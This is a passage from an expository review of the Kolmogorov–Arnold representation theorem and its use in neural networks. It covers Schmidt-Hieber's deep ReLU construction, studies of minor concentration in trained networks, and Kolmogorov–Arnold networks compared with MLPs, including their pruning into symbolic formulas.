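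A single term is enough because Schmidt-Hieber drops the requirement that the inner function $\varphi$ be continuous. For example, $\varphi$ is close to $\tfrac1{12}$ just below $x=0.5$ and jumps to $\tfrac23$ at $x=0.5$.

Doubling the digits and using base 3 keeps the hidden values of distant points apart. If the binary digits alternated without this step, the point $(0.5, 0)$ and points just to the left of $(0.5, 1)$ would have hidden values of about 0.5, although they lie on opposite edges of the square. In base 3, their values are near $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$. Numbers that can be written in base 3 with only 0s and 2s form the Cantor set, which has gaps between the values of such points.

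Because of these gaps, the outer function inherits some smoothness from the target:

$$|g(u)-g(v)|\le 2^{\beta}Q\,|u-v|^{\beta\ln 2/(n\ln 3)}$$

For a Lipschitz target with two inputs, bringing two hidden values nine times closer together halves this limit. With ten inputs, they have to come 59,049 times closer. The outer function $g$ can therefore still be very steep, but the Cantor set is sparse enough to compensate, so approximating this one-variable function is exactly as hard as approximating $f$ directly.

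For targets smoother than Lipschitz, the representation loses the extra derivatives that, in Poggio and Girosi's example, reduced the number of examples needed from a billion to 8,000. Schmidt-Hieber shows that even when the targets are the coordinate functions, which are infinitely differentiable, the outer functions satisfy no better inequality than the one for Lipschitz targets.

To turn the formula into a network, Schmidt-Hieber keeps only the first $K$ binary digits of each input. The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of unit that sets negative totals to zero. The first digit is 1 if the number is at least $\tfrac12$ and 0 otherwise. Doubling the number and subtracting that digit leaves a remainder, from which the next digit is read in the same way. For 0.75, the first digit is 1 and the remainder is 0.5, so the second digit is 1 and the remainder is 0. Two ReLUs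 can approximate each test with a steep ramp. Repeating this for each digit takes $2K$ narrow hidden layers. Near the end, a layer of $2^{Kn}+1$ units represents the outer function as a chain of straight segments.

The average error is at most a constant times $m^{-\beta}$, where $m=2^K$, and the network has about $m^n$ parameters. Standard methods achieve the same order of error with about as many parameters. With two inputs and $K=7$, the large layer has 16,385 units. Kůrková's second layer would have about 273 million for the corresponding $m=128$, although her error bound holds at every point and this one is for the average over the square.

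Only the weights of the last hidden layer depend on the target, so this network also has the fixed units and adjustable parameters that Poggio and Girosi asked for. The smoothness objection is somewhat weaker here, since the roughest function is now the inner one, which is known in advance rather than learned. But an example just to the left of $x=0.5$ still gives no information about the outer function's value for a point just to the right, because their hidden values are far apart.

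Schmidt-Hieber concludes that Kolmogorov's formula resembles a deep network more than a network with two hidden layers. Most layers of that deep network compute the inner function. He compares this structure to the common practice of reusing the early layers of a trained network and training only the last layer for a new task. The comparison is loose because, as he notes, early layers trained on real data still depend somewhat on the task. He suggests starting training from his digit-reading layers but leaves the experiment for later. Neither his work nor Kůrková's gives a reason to think that ordinary training would produce such a network.

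### Looking for the proof's geometry in trained networks

Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, agrees that the theorem's functions are too irregular to train, but thinks the debate has focused too much on the theorem's statement and too little on its proof. In the proof, the first layer arranges the inputs so that the next layer can learn the target function, but learns nothing about the target itself. Freedman suggests that early layers in trained networks might do the same.

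To look for this, one needs a feature of the inner map that one can measure. With two inputs and five hidden values, at least three of the five are constant near almost every point, because the point lies inside a block in at least three grids. We can write the derivatives of the hidden values in a table, known as the Jacobian matrix, with a row for each hidden value and a column for each input. In the ideal construction it looks like this, though the nonzero rows change from point to point:

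$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\a&0\\0&0\\0&b\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A minor is the determinant of a square block of this table. For two rows $(p,q)$ and $(r,s)$ it is $ps-qr$, and its size is the factor by which the area of a tiny square of inputs changes when we plot only those two hidden values. It is zero if either hidden value does not respond to the inputs, or if both respond in the same proportion. Of the ten pairs of rows above, only the second and fourth give a nonzero minor, $ab$. Freedman calls this pattern of a few large minors and many near zero "minor concentration". He expected training to produce much more of it than random matrices have.

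Freedman also sketched what it might mean. Suppose that, among three units in a network that analyses faces, one pair handles eyes, another noses and the third mouths. If only the minors for the nose pair are large on some image, small changes in the image affect that pair but not the others, perhaps because the network has found a nose there. Freedman offers this as a story rather than a finding. He also mentions a difficulty that came up in conversation with Boris Hanin, which is that a network may spread information over many units, where minors of small blocks would not reveal it.

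In *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, Freedman and Mulligan (2025) tested the idea on MLPs with three inputs and one hidden layer of 4 to 32 units. The activation function was GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Freedman and Mulligan trained four networks of each size on each of three targets, using the same random starting weights for all three targets. The first target was the product $\sin(\pi x_1)\sin(\pi x_2)\sin(\pi x_3)$, a continuous relative of logical "exclusive or". The second was a linear function, and the third assigned a random number to each of the 1,000 training points.

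They measured concentration by the participation ratio, which is the sum of the minors' absolute values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. Lower values mean more concentration. Four minors of 2.5 each give a ratio of 2, and minors of 9, 0, 0 and 1 give about 1.1. Freedman and Mulligan also counted minors near zero, using a threshold that about 3 percent of the 3×3 minors fall below before training. With 32 hidden units, each input gives 4,960 such minors, and the results were:

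| Target | Fit on training data ($R^2$) | 3×3 minors near zero | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of sines | 0.985 | 12.3% | 16.2 |
| Linear | 1.000 | 3.7% | 26.6 |
| Random | 0.021 | 4.9% | 21.0 |
| Before training | – | about 3% | 27.3 |

An $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit. About 740 equal minors would give a participation ratio of 27.3, and about 260 would give 16.2. So training on the product of sines concentrates the minors, but far less than in the proof, where at most one is nonzero.

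To check whether the largest minors were accidental, Freedman and Mulligan rotated the hidden layer's axes at random 400 times and measured how much the largest minor shrank. It shrank noticeably more for the networks trained on the product of sines than for the others, so the large minors belong to particular groups of units. The near-zero minors are less remarkable. Most of them result from single units, or pairs of units, that hardly respond to the given input, and units that switch off on some inputs are common in such networks. At the threshold used in the table, only 1.1 percent of the 3×3 minors were near zero without any such pair, for both the product of sines and the linear target. At a threshold a hundred times stricter, the share was 0.14 percent for the product of sines and 0.01 percent for the linear target.

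The pattern appeared when the fit reached an $R^2$ of about 0.5, and it grew during further training. It also depended on the difficulty of the target, which Freedman and Mulligan varied by changing the frequency of the sines. The pattern was clear between 0.7 and 1.2 times the original frequency, a range they called a "Goldilocks regime". But it was strongest near 1.2, where $R^2$ had dropped to about 0.85, and they do not know why.

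The random target makes it hardest to infer a network's function from this geometry. The networks in the table were trained on 250 examples per step. When each step used all 1,000, the networks trained on random numbers showed almost the same concentration as those trained on the product of sines, although they still could not fit their target. Freedman and Mulligan suspected that the hidden layer had prepared the data but the linear output could not make use of it. They froze the hidden layer and trained a second network on its activations, and this second network memorised much of the random data. Only hidden layers trained on all the examples at once worked this well. This supports Freedman's idea that the first layer prepares the data, but it also means that two networks can have nearly the same geometry even when one computes a product of sines and the other computes nothing useful.

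The theorem gives reason to expect this, since its inner map is the same for every target. Minor concentration may show which groups of units respond to a given input, but it doesn't show what those units detect or how the output uses them.

In *Scale-Agnostic Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Neural Networks*, Vanherreweghe, Freedman and Adams (2025) trained networks on a more realistic task, recognizing handwritten digits in the 784-pixel MNIST images. The networks had two hidden layers of 64, 128 or 256 units. All five networks of each size had more concentrated minors than untrained networks, and the difference was larger in the first hidden layer than in the second. The effect was just as strong for pairs of pixels at least 14 pixels apart, half the width of the image, as for pairs at any distance.

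The larger networks showed more concentration, but networks of all sizes classified about 98 percent of the test images correctly. Training on shifted copies of the images reduced the measure by about 30 percent, while accuracy fell only to 96 percent. So the strength of the pattern is a poor guide to performance here. The link to the theorem is also weaker than in the small networks, because Kolmogorov's map needs more than twice as many hidden values as inputs and these networks have fewer hidden units than pixels. Vanherreweghe and colleagues describe their study as observational and leave open whether the geometry causes learning or results from it. Freedman and Mulligan mention that penalising the pattern during training can prevent learning, but they give no measurements, and they left for later work the attempt to speed up learning by encouraging the pattern.

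Participation ratios are hard to compare between networks of different sizes because, as *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris, 2026) points out, the highest possible ratio grows with the number of hidden units. For 3×3 minors and three inputs, a ratio of 2 means perfectly even minors in a network with 4 hidden units and extreme concentration in one with 32. The earlier experiments divide each ratio by its value before training, which shows the change but not how close the network is to either extreme. The paper proposes measures that always run from 0 for even minors to 1 for a single nonzero minor, and tests them on the product-of-sines task.

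### Disturbing the hidden layer

Poggio and Girosi also wanted a representation that is stable against noise, and Dzhenzher and Freedman studied a related question in *Kolmogorov–Arnold Stability*. They proved that, for continuous targets and a countable list of distortions of the hidden values, a new outer function can compensate for any distortion on the list, provided it acts on each input's contribution before the contributions are added. Dzhenzher later extended the result to discontinuous targets.

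A distortion after the addition can make it impossible to represent a function such as $xy$, because it can undo the first layer and leave only $x$ and $y$. No function of $x$ plus a function of $y$ equals $xy$ everywhere. For any such sum, the values at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have the same total as those at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, but for $xy$ the totals are 1 and 0.

Poggio and Girosi had a different kind of stability in mind. Noise in a real network is unknown, so one cannot choose a new outer function to suit it. It also varies continuously, and Dzhenzher and Freedman could not extend their proof to continuous families of distortions. Even simple shifts are a problem. If each of the five hidden sums had its own outer function, one could shift each function to match. But all five share a single outer function, and the addresses from different grids move relative to one another as the shifts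 vary. Two addresses with very different stored values can then come arbitrarily close, and the outer function has to become arbitrarily steep between them.

Dzhenzher's *Kolmogorov-Arnold Against Bounded Translations* gives a partial way around this. It makes the outer function constant within a distance $C$ of every address and spaces the addresses more than $2C$ apart. A shift of up to $C$ then leaves the stored value unchanged, so one outer function works for all such shifts, including unknown ones. The result is only approximate, and the usual rounds of correction cannot be applied because the proof does not control how rough the remaining error is. One also has to know $C$ before choosing the inner functions.

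The tolerated shift is small relative to the hidden values. With 10,000 addresses in a grid, it is less than 1/20,000 of the range the addresses cover. A more accurate approximation needs a finer grid, which makes that fraction even smaller.

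## The case for building networks from learned one-variable functions

Kolmogorov's inner functions are rough because a small, fixed set of them has to represent every continuous target exactly. A network for a single task only has to approximate one function. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this freedom in *KAN* to design what they named Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs. These networks still apply learned functions of one variable and add up the results, but they can have any number of layers and units, and they learn all their functions from examples of the one target.

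Whether this approach works depends on the functions that networks have to learn in practice. Liu and colleagues expect most functions in science and daily life to be smooth and to consist of simple steps that each involve only a few variables. They liken this view to that of physicists, who often care more about typical cases than worst ones. Networks don't have to be trained on the worst targets, so Girosi and Poggio's earlier objection that the theorem's functions can be too irregular to learn need not rule out the approach.

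Extra layers should help too. Liu and colleagues give the example

$$f(a,b,c,d)=e^{\sin(a^2+b^2)\,+\,\sin(c^2+d^2)}$$

The function exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)) can be computed in three rounds of applying smooth one-variable functions and adding the results. The first round squares the four inputs and adds the squares in pairs, the second takes the sine of each sum and adds the sines, and the third applies the exponential. Kolmogorov's formula has only two rounds, and this function may have no smooth representation with so few.

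### Layers, edge functions and grids

Where an MLP has a weight on each connection, a KAN has a learned function, known as an edge function, and its units only add. A layer that turns $n_{\text{in}}$ numbers into $n_{\text{out}}$ numbers computes

$$x'_q=\sum_{p=1}^{n_{\text{in}}}\varphi_{q,p}(x_p),\qquad q=1,\dots,n_{\text{out}}$$

The edge functions $\varphi_{q,p}$ form a table with a row for each output and a column for each input. It is like an MLP's weight matrix, except that each entry is a function applied to an input instead of a number that multiplies it.

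Kolmogorov's formula has two such layers, one of inner functions and one of outer functions. Liu and colleagues write its shape as $[n, 2n+1, 1]$, which lists the number of inputs, hidden sums and outputs. A network can stack any number of these layers, and the four-variable example above fits the shape $[4,2,1,1]$.

Each edge function has two parts:

$$\varphi(x)=w_b\,\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}+w_s\sum_{i=1}^{G+k}c_i\,B_i(x)$$

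The first part is a multiple of the SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, which is the activation function in many ordinary networks. The second is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces of degree $k$ on a grid of $G$ intervals. Liu and colleagues usually use cubic pieces, so $k=3$. Each $B_i$ is a bump that is zero outside a few neighbouring intervals, so raising the coefficient $c_i$ raises the curve only on those intervals. Training adjusts all the coefficients and both scale factors, $w_b$ and $w_s$.

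The splines start out close to zero, so at first every edge function is nearly a multiple of the SiLU and the KAN is nearly an ordinary MLP. Training then changes the shapes of these functions. Hidden values can drift outside the interval that a grid covers, so the software moves the grids during training to cover them.

A $[2,5,1]$ network has 10 edge functions in its first layer and 5 in its second, 15 in total. Each has $G+k$ spline coefficients, so the network has about $15G$ parameters when the grid is fine. With cubic splines and two scale factors per edge, the exact number is 150 for $G=5$ and 825 for $G=50$. An MLP of the same shape has 21 parameters. KANs usually need far fewer units than MLPs, which Liu and colleagues hope will make up for the extra parameters.

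Splines also allow grid refinement, which means training a network with coarse grids, replacing each spline with the closest match on a finer grid, and continuing training. Actor, Harper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging KANs for Expedient Training of Multichannel MLPs* that the finer spline can reproduce the old curve exactly if the new grid keeps all the old grid points. This is true when going from 5 to 10 equal intervals. Liu and colleagues also go from 3 to 5, where it is not true, so their method fits the new curve to the old one by least squares.

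Liu and colleagues tried refinement on the target $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ with 1,000 training examples. They started a $[2,5,1]$ network at $G=3$ and refined it every 200 steps until $G=1000$. Training error dropped at each refinement except the last. Error on new examples fell until about $G=50$ and then rose because the network had begun to overfit. They had expected the rise to begin near $G=67$, where $15G$ reaches the number of examples. A $[2,1,1]$ network, which has only three edge functions, did better on new examples and could use finer grids before overfitting. That shape matches the formula exactly, so choosing it requires either knowing the formula or finding the shape by pruning, which removes units that contribute little.

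### How the error falls as the grid gets finer

An ordinary spline in several variables needs a grid in every direction, so the number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of inputs, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. For cubic splines with 100 inputs and $N$ parameters, the error shrinks only as $N^{-0.04}$, so doubling the parameters reduces it by less than 3 percent.

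A KAN needs grids only for functions of one variable, and Liu and colleagues turned this into an approximation theorem. Suppose that one can write the target exactly as a stack of KAN layers,

$$f=\Phi_{L-1}\circ\cdots\circ\Phi_1\circ\Phi_0$$

and that every edge function in the stack has $k+1$ continuous derivatives. Then some choice of degree-$k$ splines on $G$ intervals gives a network $f_G$ with

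$$\max_{\mathbf{x}}|f(\mathbf{x})-f_G(\mathbf{x})|\le C\,G^{-k-1}$$

where $C$ depends on the target and on the way one has written it, but not on $G$. With cubic splines, doubling the grid size divides this bound by 16, whatever the number of inputs.

The proof starts from the standard result that a degree-$k$ spline can approximate such a one-variable function with an error of order $G^{-k-1}$. It then replaces the exact layers with spline layers one at a time. Each replacement introduces an error of this order, which later layers can enlarge only by a factor that depends on how steep they are and how many terms they sum. The total error is at most the sum of the $L$ errors, so it is of the same order.

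The target $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$, shows where the constant $C$ comes from. If each of the three splines is off by at most $\delta$, the sum of the two inner ones is off by at most $2\delta$. That sum is at most about 2, where the exponential has a slope of about 7.4, so the output can be off by about $14.8\delta$. The outer spline's error adds another $\delta$, for a total of about $15.8\delta$. More inputs, more layers or steeper curves raise the constant. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ depends on the number of inputs but leave open how strongly.

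The argument depends mostly on its premise that the target function already has a smooth representation. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem does not supply one, because its inner functions cannot all be smooth. Adding layers does not remove the problem, because Vitushkin showed that some smooth functions of many variables cannot be built from equally smooth one-variable functions, no matter how many times they are composed.

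Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, worked out what happens without the premise. They consider all functions of $d$ inputs whose partial derivatives up to order $n$ exist, are continuous and stay between $-1$ and $1$, as the function itself does. If a spline KAN of fixed shape can approximate every one of them to within $\varepsilon$, its number of parameters $P$ satisfies

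$$P\ge c\left(\frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/(4n)}$$

for every $\varepsilon$ up to a threshold $\varepsilon_0$. Neither $c$ nor $\varepsilon_0$ depends on the number of inputs. For $n=1$ and an error of a sixteenth of the threshold, the right-hand side is $c\cdot2^d$. That is about a thousand times $c$ for ten inputs and $10^{30}$ times $c$ for a hundred.

The proof divides the cube into small cells and considers functions with a low bump in some cells and none in the others. The limits on the derivatives allow roughly $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$ bumps that are still high enough to matter at accuracy $\varepsilon$. A network that approximates the whole class has to reproduce every pattern of bumps and gaps. An MLP with $W$ parameters can do this for at most about $W^2$ cells, and translating a KAN into an MLP can square the number of parameters, so $P^4$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon^{-d/n}$.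 The result holds for any number of layers, but only for KANs without the SiLU term.

Liu and colleagues themselves wrote that no method escapes the curse of dimensionality on such broad classes of functions. Their claim concerns targets that have a smooth representation, and even there the measured error fell more slowly than the theorem shows is possible. With the $[2,1,1]$ network, the root-mean-square error on new examples shrank roughly like $G^{-3}$ instead of $G^{-4}$, so doubling the grid size divided it by about 8 instead of 16. A few examples, probably near the edges of the domain, had much larger errors than the rest, and the median error shrank at a rate closer to $G^{-4}$. But the theorem bounds the error at every point, including the edges, so splines that are accurate there also exist, and training on the available data did not find them.

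### How much of the theorem remains

A network with any number of layers, smooth functions and no universal inner map has little left of Kolmogorov's construction. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* puts it mildly in its abstract: this 2025 review describes the design as "merely inspired" by the theorem. Vikas Dhiman, who reviewed the KAN paper, was blunter in a comment on Gunnar_Zarncke's post *KAN* (2024) on the forum LessWrong. He makes four criticisms:

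- MLPs also have learnable activation functions, depending on what one counts as an activation function.
- The paper hardly uses the theorem, so the networks should not carry its name.
- KANs are MLPs whose activation functions are the basis functions of a spline.
- KANs do not beat the curse of dimensionality, and if they did, MLPs would too.

One of Liu and colleagues' own results supports the complaint about the name. The theorem represents a four-input function with nine hidden units in a single layer, but a KAN of that shape, $[4,9,1]$, did much worse on a nested four-input function than one of shape $[4,2,2,1]$.

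The claim that KANs are MLPs is easiest to check for splines of degree 1, which are chains of straight segments. Their basis functions are triangles, such as the one that rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=0.5$ and returns to 0 at $x=1$. Three ReLUs reproduce it:

$$B(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

At $x=0.75$ this gives $1.5-1+0=0.5$, as it should. Every such spline is a sum of triangles and therefore a sum of shifted ReLUs. A KAN layer made of these splines computes

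$$x'_q=\sum_p\sum_i W_{qpi}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_p-t_i)$$

where the $t_i$ are the grid points. This is an MLP layer in which many ReLU units with different constants read the same input. The same works for cubic splines if one cubes the output of each ReLU. In the other direction, a weight times an activation function is already an edge function, so an MLP is a KAN whose curves are all multiples of one another.

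Schoots and colleagues give explicit methods for converting ReLU networks to KANs with piecewise-linear edge functions, and back. A KAN layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 edge functions, and if each has ten segments, the ReLU version needs 40,960 units. They find that the number of nonzero weights does not grow, because each of these units handles a single input of the layer. In *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024) include zero weights in the count. A KAN of width $W$ with $L$ layers and $G$ grid intervals has on the order of $GW^2L$ parameters, while the equivalent MLP has on the order of $G^2W^4L$. Converting an MLP to a KAN keeps the width the same and requires at most twice as many layers and only two grid intervals.

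So a KAN with fine grids may represent some functions more compactly than an MLP, although Wang and colleagues do not know whether a smaller translation exists for deep networks. They also note that the equivalence is not exact when the KAN includes the SiLU term, because no finite combination of polynomial pieces equals the SiLU. This exception only slightly weakens Dhiman's argument, since the SiLU is itself a standard MLP activation function.

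Dhiman's point about dimensionality holds up well. Ni and colleagues' lower bound shows that spline KANs cannot escape the curse of dimensionality in general. They also cite older work by Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Tomaso Poggio and others, which found favourable rates for MLPs when the target combines $d$ inputs two at a time, as in a knockout tournament, with a function that has $n$ derivatives at each step. An MLP with matching connections reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ with on the order of $(d-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/n}$ units, so here too the number of inputs does not enter the exponent. The target is easy to approximate because of its structure, and both KANs and MLPs can benefit from that.

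### Why an equivalent network might still be better

Two networks that can represent the same functions may still train differently. Training takes small steps in the parameters, and how a step changes the function depends on what the parameters stand for. In the formula for the triangle above, increasing the first coefficient from 2 to 2.1 changes the function everywhere to the right of zero, by 0.1 at $x=1$ and by 1 at $x=10$. Changing a spline coefficient changes only the height of one bump.

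Actor and colleagues made this precise. If a matrix $A$ converts spline coefficients into ReLU coefficients $w$, then an ordinary training step on the spline coefficients has the effect

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,AA^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla L(w)$$

where $L$ is the error and $\eta$ the step size. Without the factor $AA^{\mathsf T}$ this would be an ordinary step on the ReLU coefficients. The factor helps because ReLUs with neighbouring constants are almost the same curve. Raising one coefficient and lowering the next hardly changes the function, so the error is nearly flat in that direction and training makes slow progress along it. For a least-squares fit, Actor and colleagues show that the ratio between the error's strongest and weakest curvature stays bounded for splines as the grid gets finer, but grows without limit for ReLUs.

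They tested this on a function of two variables with a crease in it, and gave every run the same amount of computation. The KANs all had the shape $[2,5,1]$. These are the average squared errors over five random starts:

| Network | Parameters | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| KAN with ReLU coefficients, fine grid throughout | 230 | 1.35 |
| KAN with spline coefficients, fine grid throughout | 230 | 0.0025 |
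| KAN with ReLU coefficients, refined in stages | 230 | 0.0106 |
| KAN with spline coefficients, refined in stages | 230 | 0.00004 |
| MLP with one hidden layer of 30 units | 120 | 0.0010 |
| MLP with two hidden layers of 20 units | 500 | 0.0003 |

The four KANs can represent the same functions, so the differences between them come from training alone. The KAN that had a fine grid throughout did worse than an MLP with half as many parameters, so splines alone were not enough to beat the MLPs here. A KAN whose grid was refined gradually had one-ninth the error of the larger MLP. On a smoothed version of "exclusive or", a KAN trained this way had about a twelfth of the error of an MLP with more parameters.

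This is a good answer to the objection that KANs are nothing new, but it relies on the advantages of splines, not on Kolmogorov's theorem. Actor and colleagues present their method as a faster way to train a certain class of MLPs.

A KAN might also be easier to read. Schoots and colleagues suggest training an ordinary ReLU network, translating it into a KAN and then examining the KAN. But in their translation, every edge function after the first layer is a weight times a ReLU, sometimes with a constant added. Its plot is a line with one bend, and the plots together contain the same information as the table of weights. The case for readability is stronger for a KAN trained from the start. In the $[2,1,1]$ network for $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, one curve shows the sine, which a ReLU network would need dozens of units to represent, and three curves show everything the network does.

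### Accuracy and cost

Liu and colleagues compared KANs and MLPs on five functions that they knew to have smooth representations. One was the product $xy$, and another was

$$\exp\left(\frac1{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\sin^2\frac{\pi x_i}{2}\right)$$

which has 100 inputs but fits a $[100,1,1]$ network. They gave each KAN a suitable shape, refined its grid in stages up to $G=1000$, and trained MLPs of various sizes with the same optimizer for the same 1,800 steps. The KANs' errors fell almost as fast as the fourth power of the number of parameters. The MLPs improved more slowly and soon levelled off.

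Ni and colleagues revisited four of these targets, leaving out $xy$ because cubic splines represent it almost perfectly on any grid. They built KANs by hand from the known formulas and translated them into MLPs with cubed ReLUs. Before any training, the MLPs had the same test errors as the KANs, though they had more parameters. MLPs of this kind can therefore represent the accurate solutions, and the levelling-off in the original experiment does not show a limit on what MLPs can express. This result is of limited use to someone who has to train a network without knowing the formula.

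A harder test of the premise uses functions with no known smooth representation. Liu and colleagues chose 15 functions from mathematics and physics, such as Bessel functions, each with two inputs. On all 15, the best KAN had a lower test error than the best MLP, by a factor of about 1.2 to over 300. This suggests that useful smooth representations, at least approximate ones, are fairly common. However, the curse of dimensionality hardly matters with only two inputs, and the test cannot show whether such representations are common among functions of many variables.

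Liu and colleagues tested KANs and MLPs on 27 equations from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks and found their performance comparable on average. They had pruned some of the KANs and built others by hand. The fully connected KANs, which were five units wide like the MLPs, had lower error than the MLPs on 13 equations and higher error on 14. Liu and colleagues suspect that the equations are too simple for KANs to gain much, since most of them depend on their variables smoothly or without oscillating.

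Some of the KANs found shorter representations than their designers had. For adding velocities in special relativity, Liu and colleagues had planned on five layers, but a pruned network managed with two. An identity from physics explains how this is possible:

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv}=\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v\right)$$

At $u=v=0.5$, both sides equal 0.8. The identity needs only one hidden unit, but the pruned network had two, so it may have used a different representation. Still, a target function can be much simpler when written with one-variable functions than its usual formula suggests.

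The largest gain in the paper came from the Poisson equation, a differential equation that describes electric potentials, among other things. A KAN with two layers and ten hidden units reached a squared error of about $10^{-7}$ with roughly 100 parameters, while an MLP with four layers of width 100 and about 10,000 parameters reached $10^{-5}$. Liu and colleagues caution that the true solution was a short formula, $\sin(\pi x)\sin(\pi y^2)$, which may have favoured the KAN. They also report that their KANs typically took about ten times as long to train as MLPs. The paper's first abstract, from April 2024, claimed that KANs outperform MLPs without limiting the kind of task. The version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025 restricts the claim to "small-scale AI + Science tasks".

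Other groups began comparing the two kinds of network more strictly within months of the first version. Ni and colleagues summarise two comparisons from 2024. Runpeng Yu and colleagues matched the number of parameters and the amount of computation, and found that MLPs usually did better except at fitting formulas. They attributed the KANs' advantage there largely to the splines. Khemraj Shukla and colleagues found spline KANs less accurate and less efficient than MLPs on the scientific problems they tried.

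Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024) reach a similar verdict in the September 2025 revision of their survey, also titled *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*. They conclude that KANs beat MLPs only at finding formulas, do worse on standard benchmarks, including image recognition, and run between 1.36 and 100 times slower. The range is wide because it combines studies with different software and tasks, so it can't be used to predict how slow a particular KAN will be.

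Hou and colleagues' explanation for the poor results on images is less convincing. They argue that splines are smooth and suppress the sharp edges and fine textures that images contain. But in a KAN that reads pixels, the first splines act on each pixel's brightness, not its position, so a sharp edge in the image does not require a sharp bend in any spline. Wang and colleagues' experiments are also evidence against the explanation. MLPs tend to learn slow variations in a target before fast ones, and this tendency is weaker in KANs. Wang and colleagues consider this an advantage for scientific problems with rapid oscillations and part of the reason KANs easily fit noise.

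Experiments by Ni and colleagues suggest that how the inputs interact matters more. Each target is a sum of terms, and each term applies a fixed curve to a weighted sum of $s$ inputs. If the curve is a square and $s=1$, a target might be $x_1^2+x_2^2$. With $s=2$, it might contain $(x_1+x_2)^2$, and therefore the product $x_1x_2$. Ni and colleagues trained KANs and MLPs of many sizes on these targets and compared the best of each kind within the same parameter limit.

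For squares with 16 inputs, the KANs were clearly better at moderate budgets when $s=1$. Their lead shrank sharply when each term involved several inputs, and the MLPs generally did better at the smallest budgets. At the largest budgets, the KANs did better for every $s$. Squares favor KANs because a cubic spline can reproduce a square exactly, and Ni and colleagues report that the ranking changes with the curve.

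They also trained both kinds of network on the 60,000 training images of MNIST. With at most 5,000 parameters, the MLPs recognised 87.5 percent of the test digits and the KANs 54.8 percent. With up to 500,000, the MLPs reached 98.6 percent and the KANs 97.3 percent. Much of the gap between the small networks probably arises because each connection uses one parameter in an MLP but at least four in a KAN with cubic splines. With 784 pixels as inputs, 5,000 parameters are enough for six hidden units in an MLP but only one in such a KAN.

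The gap was far larger when Ni and colleagues gave every training image a random label, so that the networks could only memorise. With up to 500,000 parameters, the MLPs learned all 60,000 labels, while the KANs got 19.4 percent right, compared with about 10 percent for guessing. This is surprising because KANs have a reputation for fitting noise. A likely reason is that a fine grid lets a KAN fit small variations along a single input, but distinguishing one image from thousands of others requires combining many pixels, which depends more on having many units than on having flexible curves.

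## How a trained network of curves is turned into an explanation

Liu and colleagues, who designed KANs, care more about being able to read a trained network than about image recognition. But even a $[2,5,1]$ network has 15 edge functions, and plotting them all does not explain what the network computes. They therefore propose a procedure that removes most of the curves and replaces the rest with formulas.

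### From training to formula

The procedure starts during training, with two penalties that favour networks with few active curves. Liu and colleagues measure the size of an edge function by its average absolute value over the $N$ inputs it receives:

$$|\varphi|_1=\frac1N\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left|\varphi(x^{(s)})\right|$$

The L1 penalty for a layer, $|\Phi|_1$, is the sum of the sizes of its edge functions. The entropy penalty depends on how evenly that total is spread among them:

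$$S(\Phi)=-\sum_{p,q}\frac{|\varphi_{q,p}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}\,\log\frac{|\varphi_{q,p}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}$$

Training then minimises

$$\text{prediction error}+\lambda\sum_{l}\bigl(|\Phi_l|_1+S(\Phi_l)\bigr)$$

where $l$ runs over the layers and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalties. The L1 penalty is the same for ten curves of size 0.1 as for two curves of size 0.5. The entropy penalty is about 2.3 for the ten small curves but only 0.7 for the two large ones, so it rewards concentrating the work in a few curves. Without it, Liu and colleagues ended up with many duplicates.

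Next, the software prunes the network. For each hidden unit, it finds the largest curve leading in and the largest curve leading out, and removes the unit unless both are larger than 0.01. The user then plots the remaining curves, with the smaller ones drawn fainter.

If a curve looks like a known function $f$, such as a sine or a logarithm, the user can replace it with

$$c\,f(ax+b)+d$$

The constants are needed because the learned curves are rarely in standard form. For example, a network could learn $\sin(\pi x)+0.4$ on one connection and $y^2-0.4$ on another, and the offsets would cancel in the sum. The software tries a grid of values for $a$ and $b$ and finds $c$ and $d$ by linear regression. It can also suggest functions that fit the curve, or pick the best match for every curve automatically. Training then resumes on the constants alone, and an algebra program writes out the formula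 for the whole network.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate this on $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ with a hypothetical user called Alice. She starts with a $[2,5,1]$ network. After training with the penalties, four of the five hidden units contribute almost nothing, and pruning removes them. This leaves a $[2,1,1]$ network with three curves, which Alice recognises as a sine, a parabola and an exponential. Once the constants have settled, the software returns

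$$1.0\,e^{1.0\,y^2+1.0\,\sin(3.14x)}$$

The error also falls to the limit of the computer's precision, so Alice knows she has chosen the right functions. Measured data would not give her such a clear signal, because noise keeps even the correct formula from fitting exactly.

The number of hidden units that remain depends on the strength of the penalties, $\lambda$. In one test with five hidden units, all five stayed active at $\lambda=0$. Two remained at $\lambda=0.001$, nearly identical except for a minus sign, and one remained at $\lambda=0.1$. An unlucky random start can also leave more units than the formula needs.

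### A shorter route than expected

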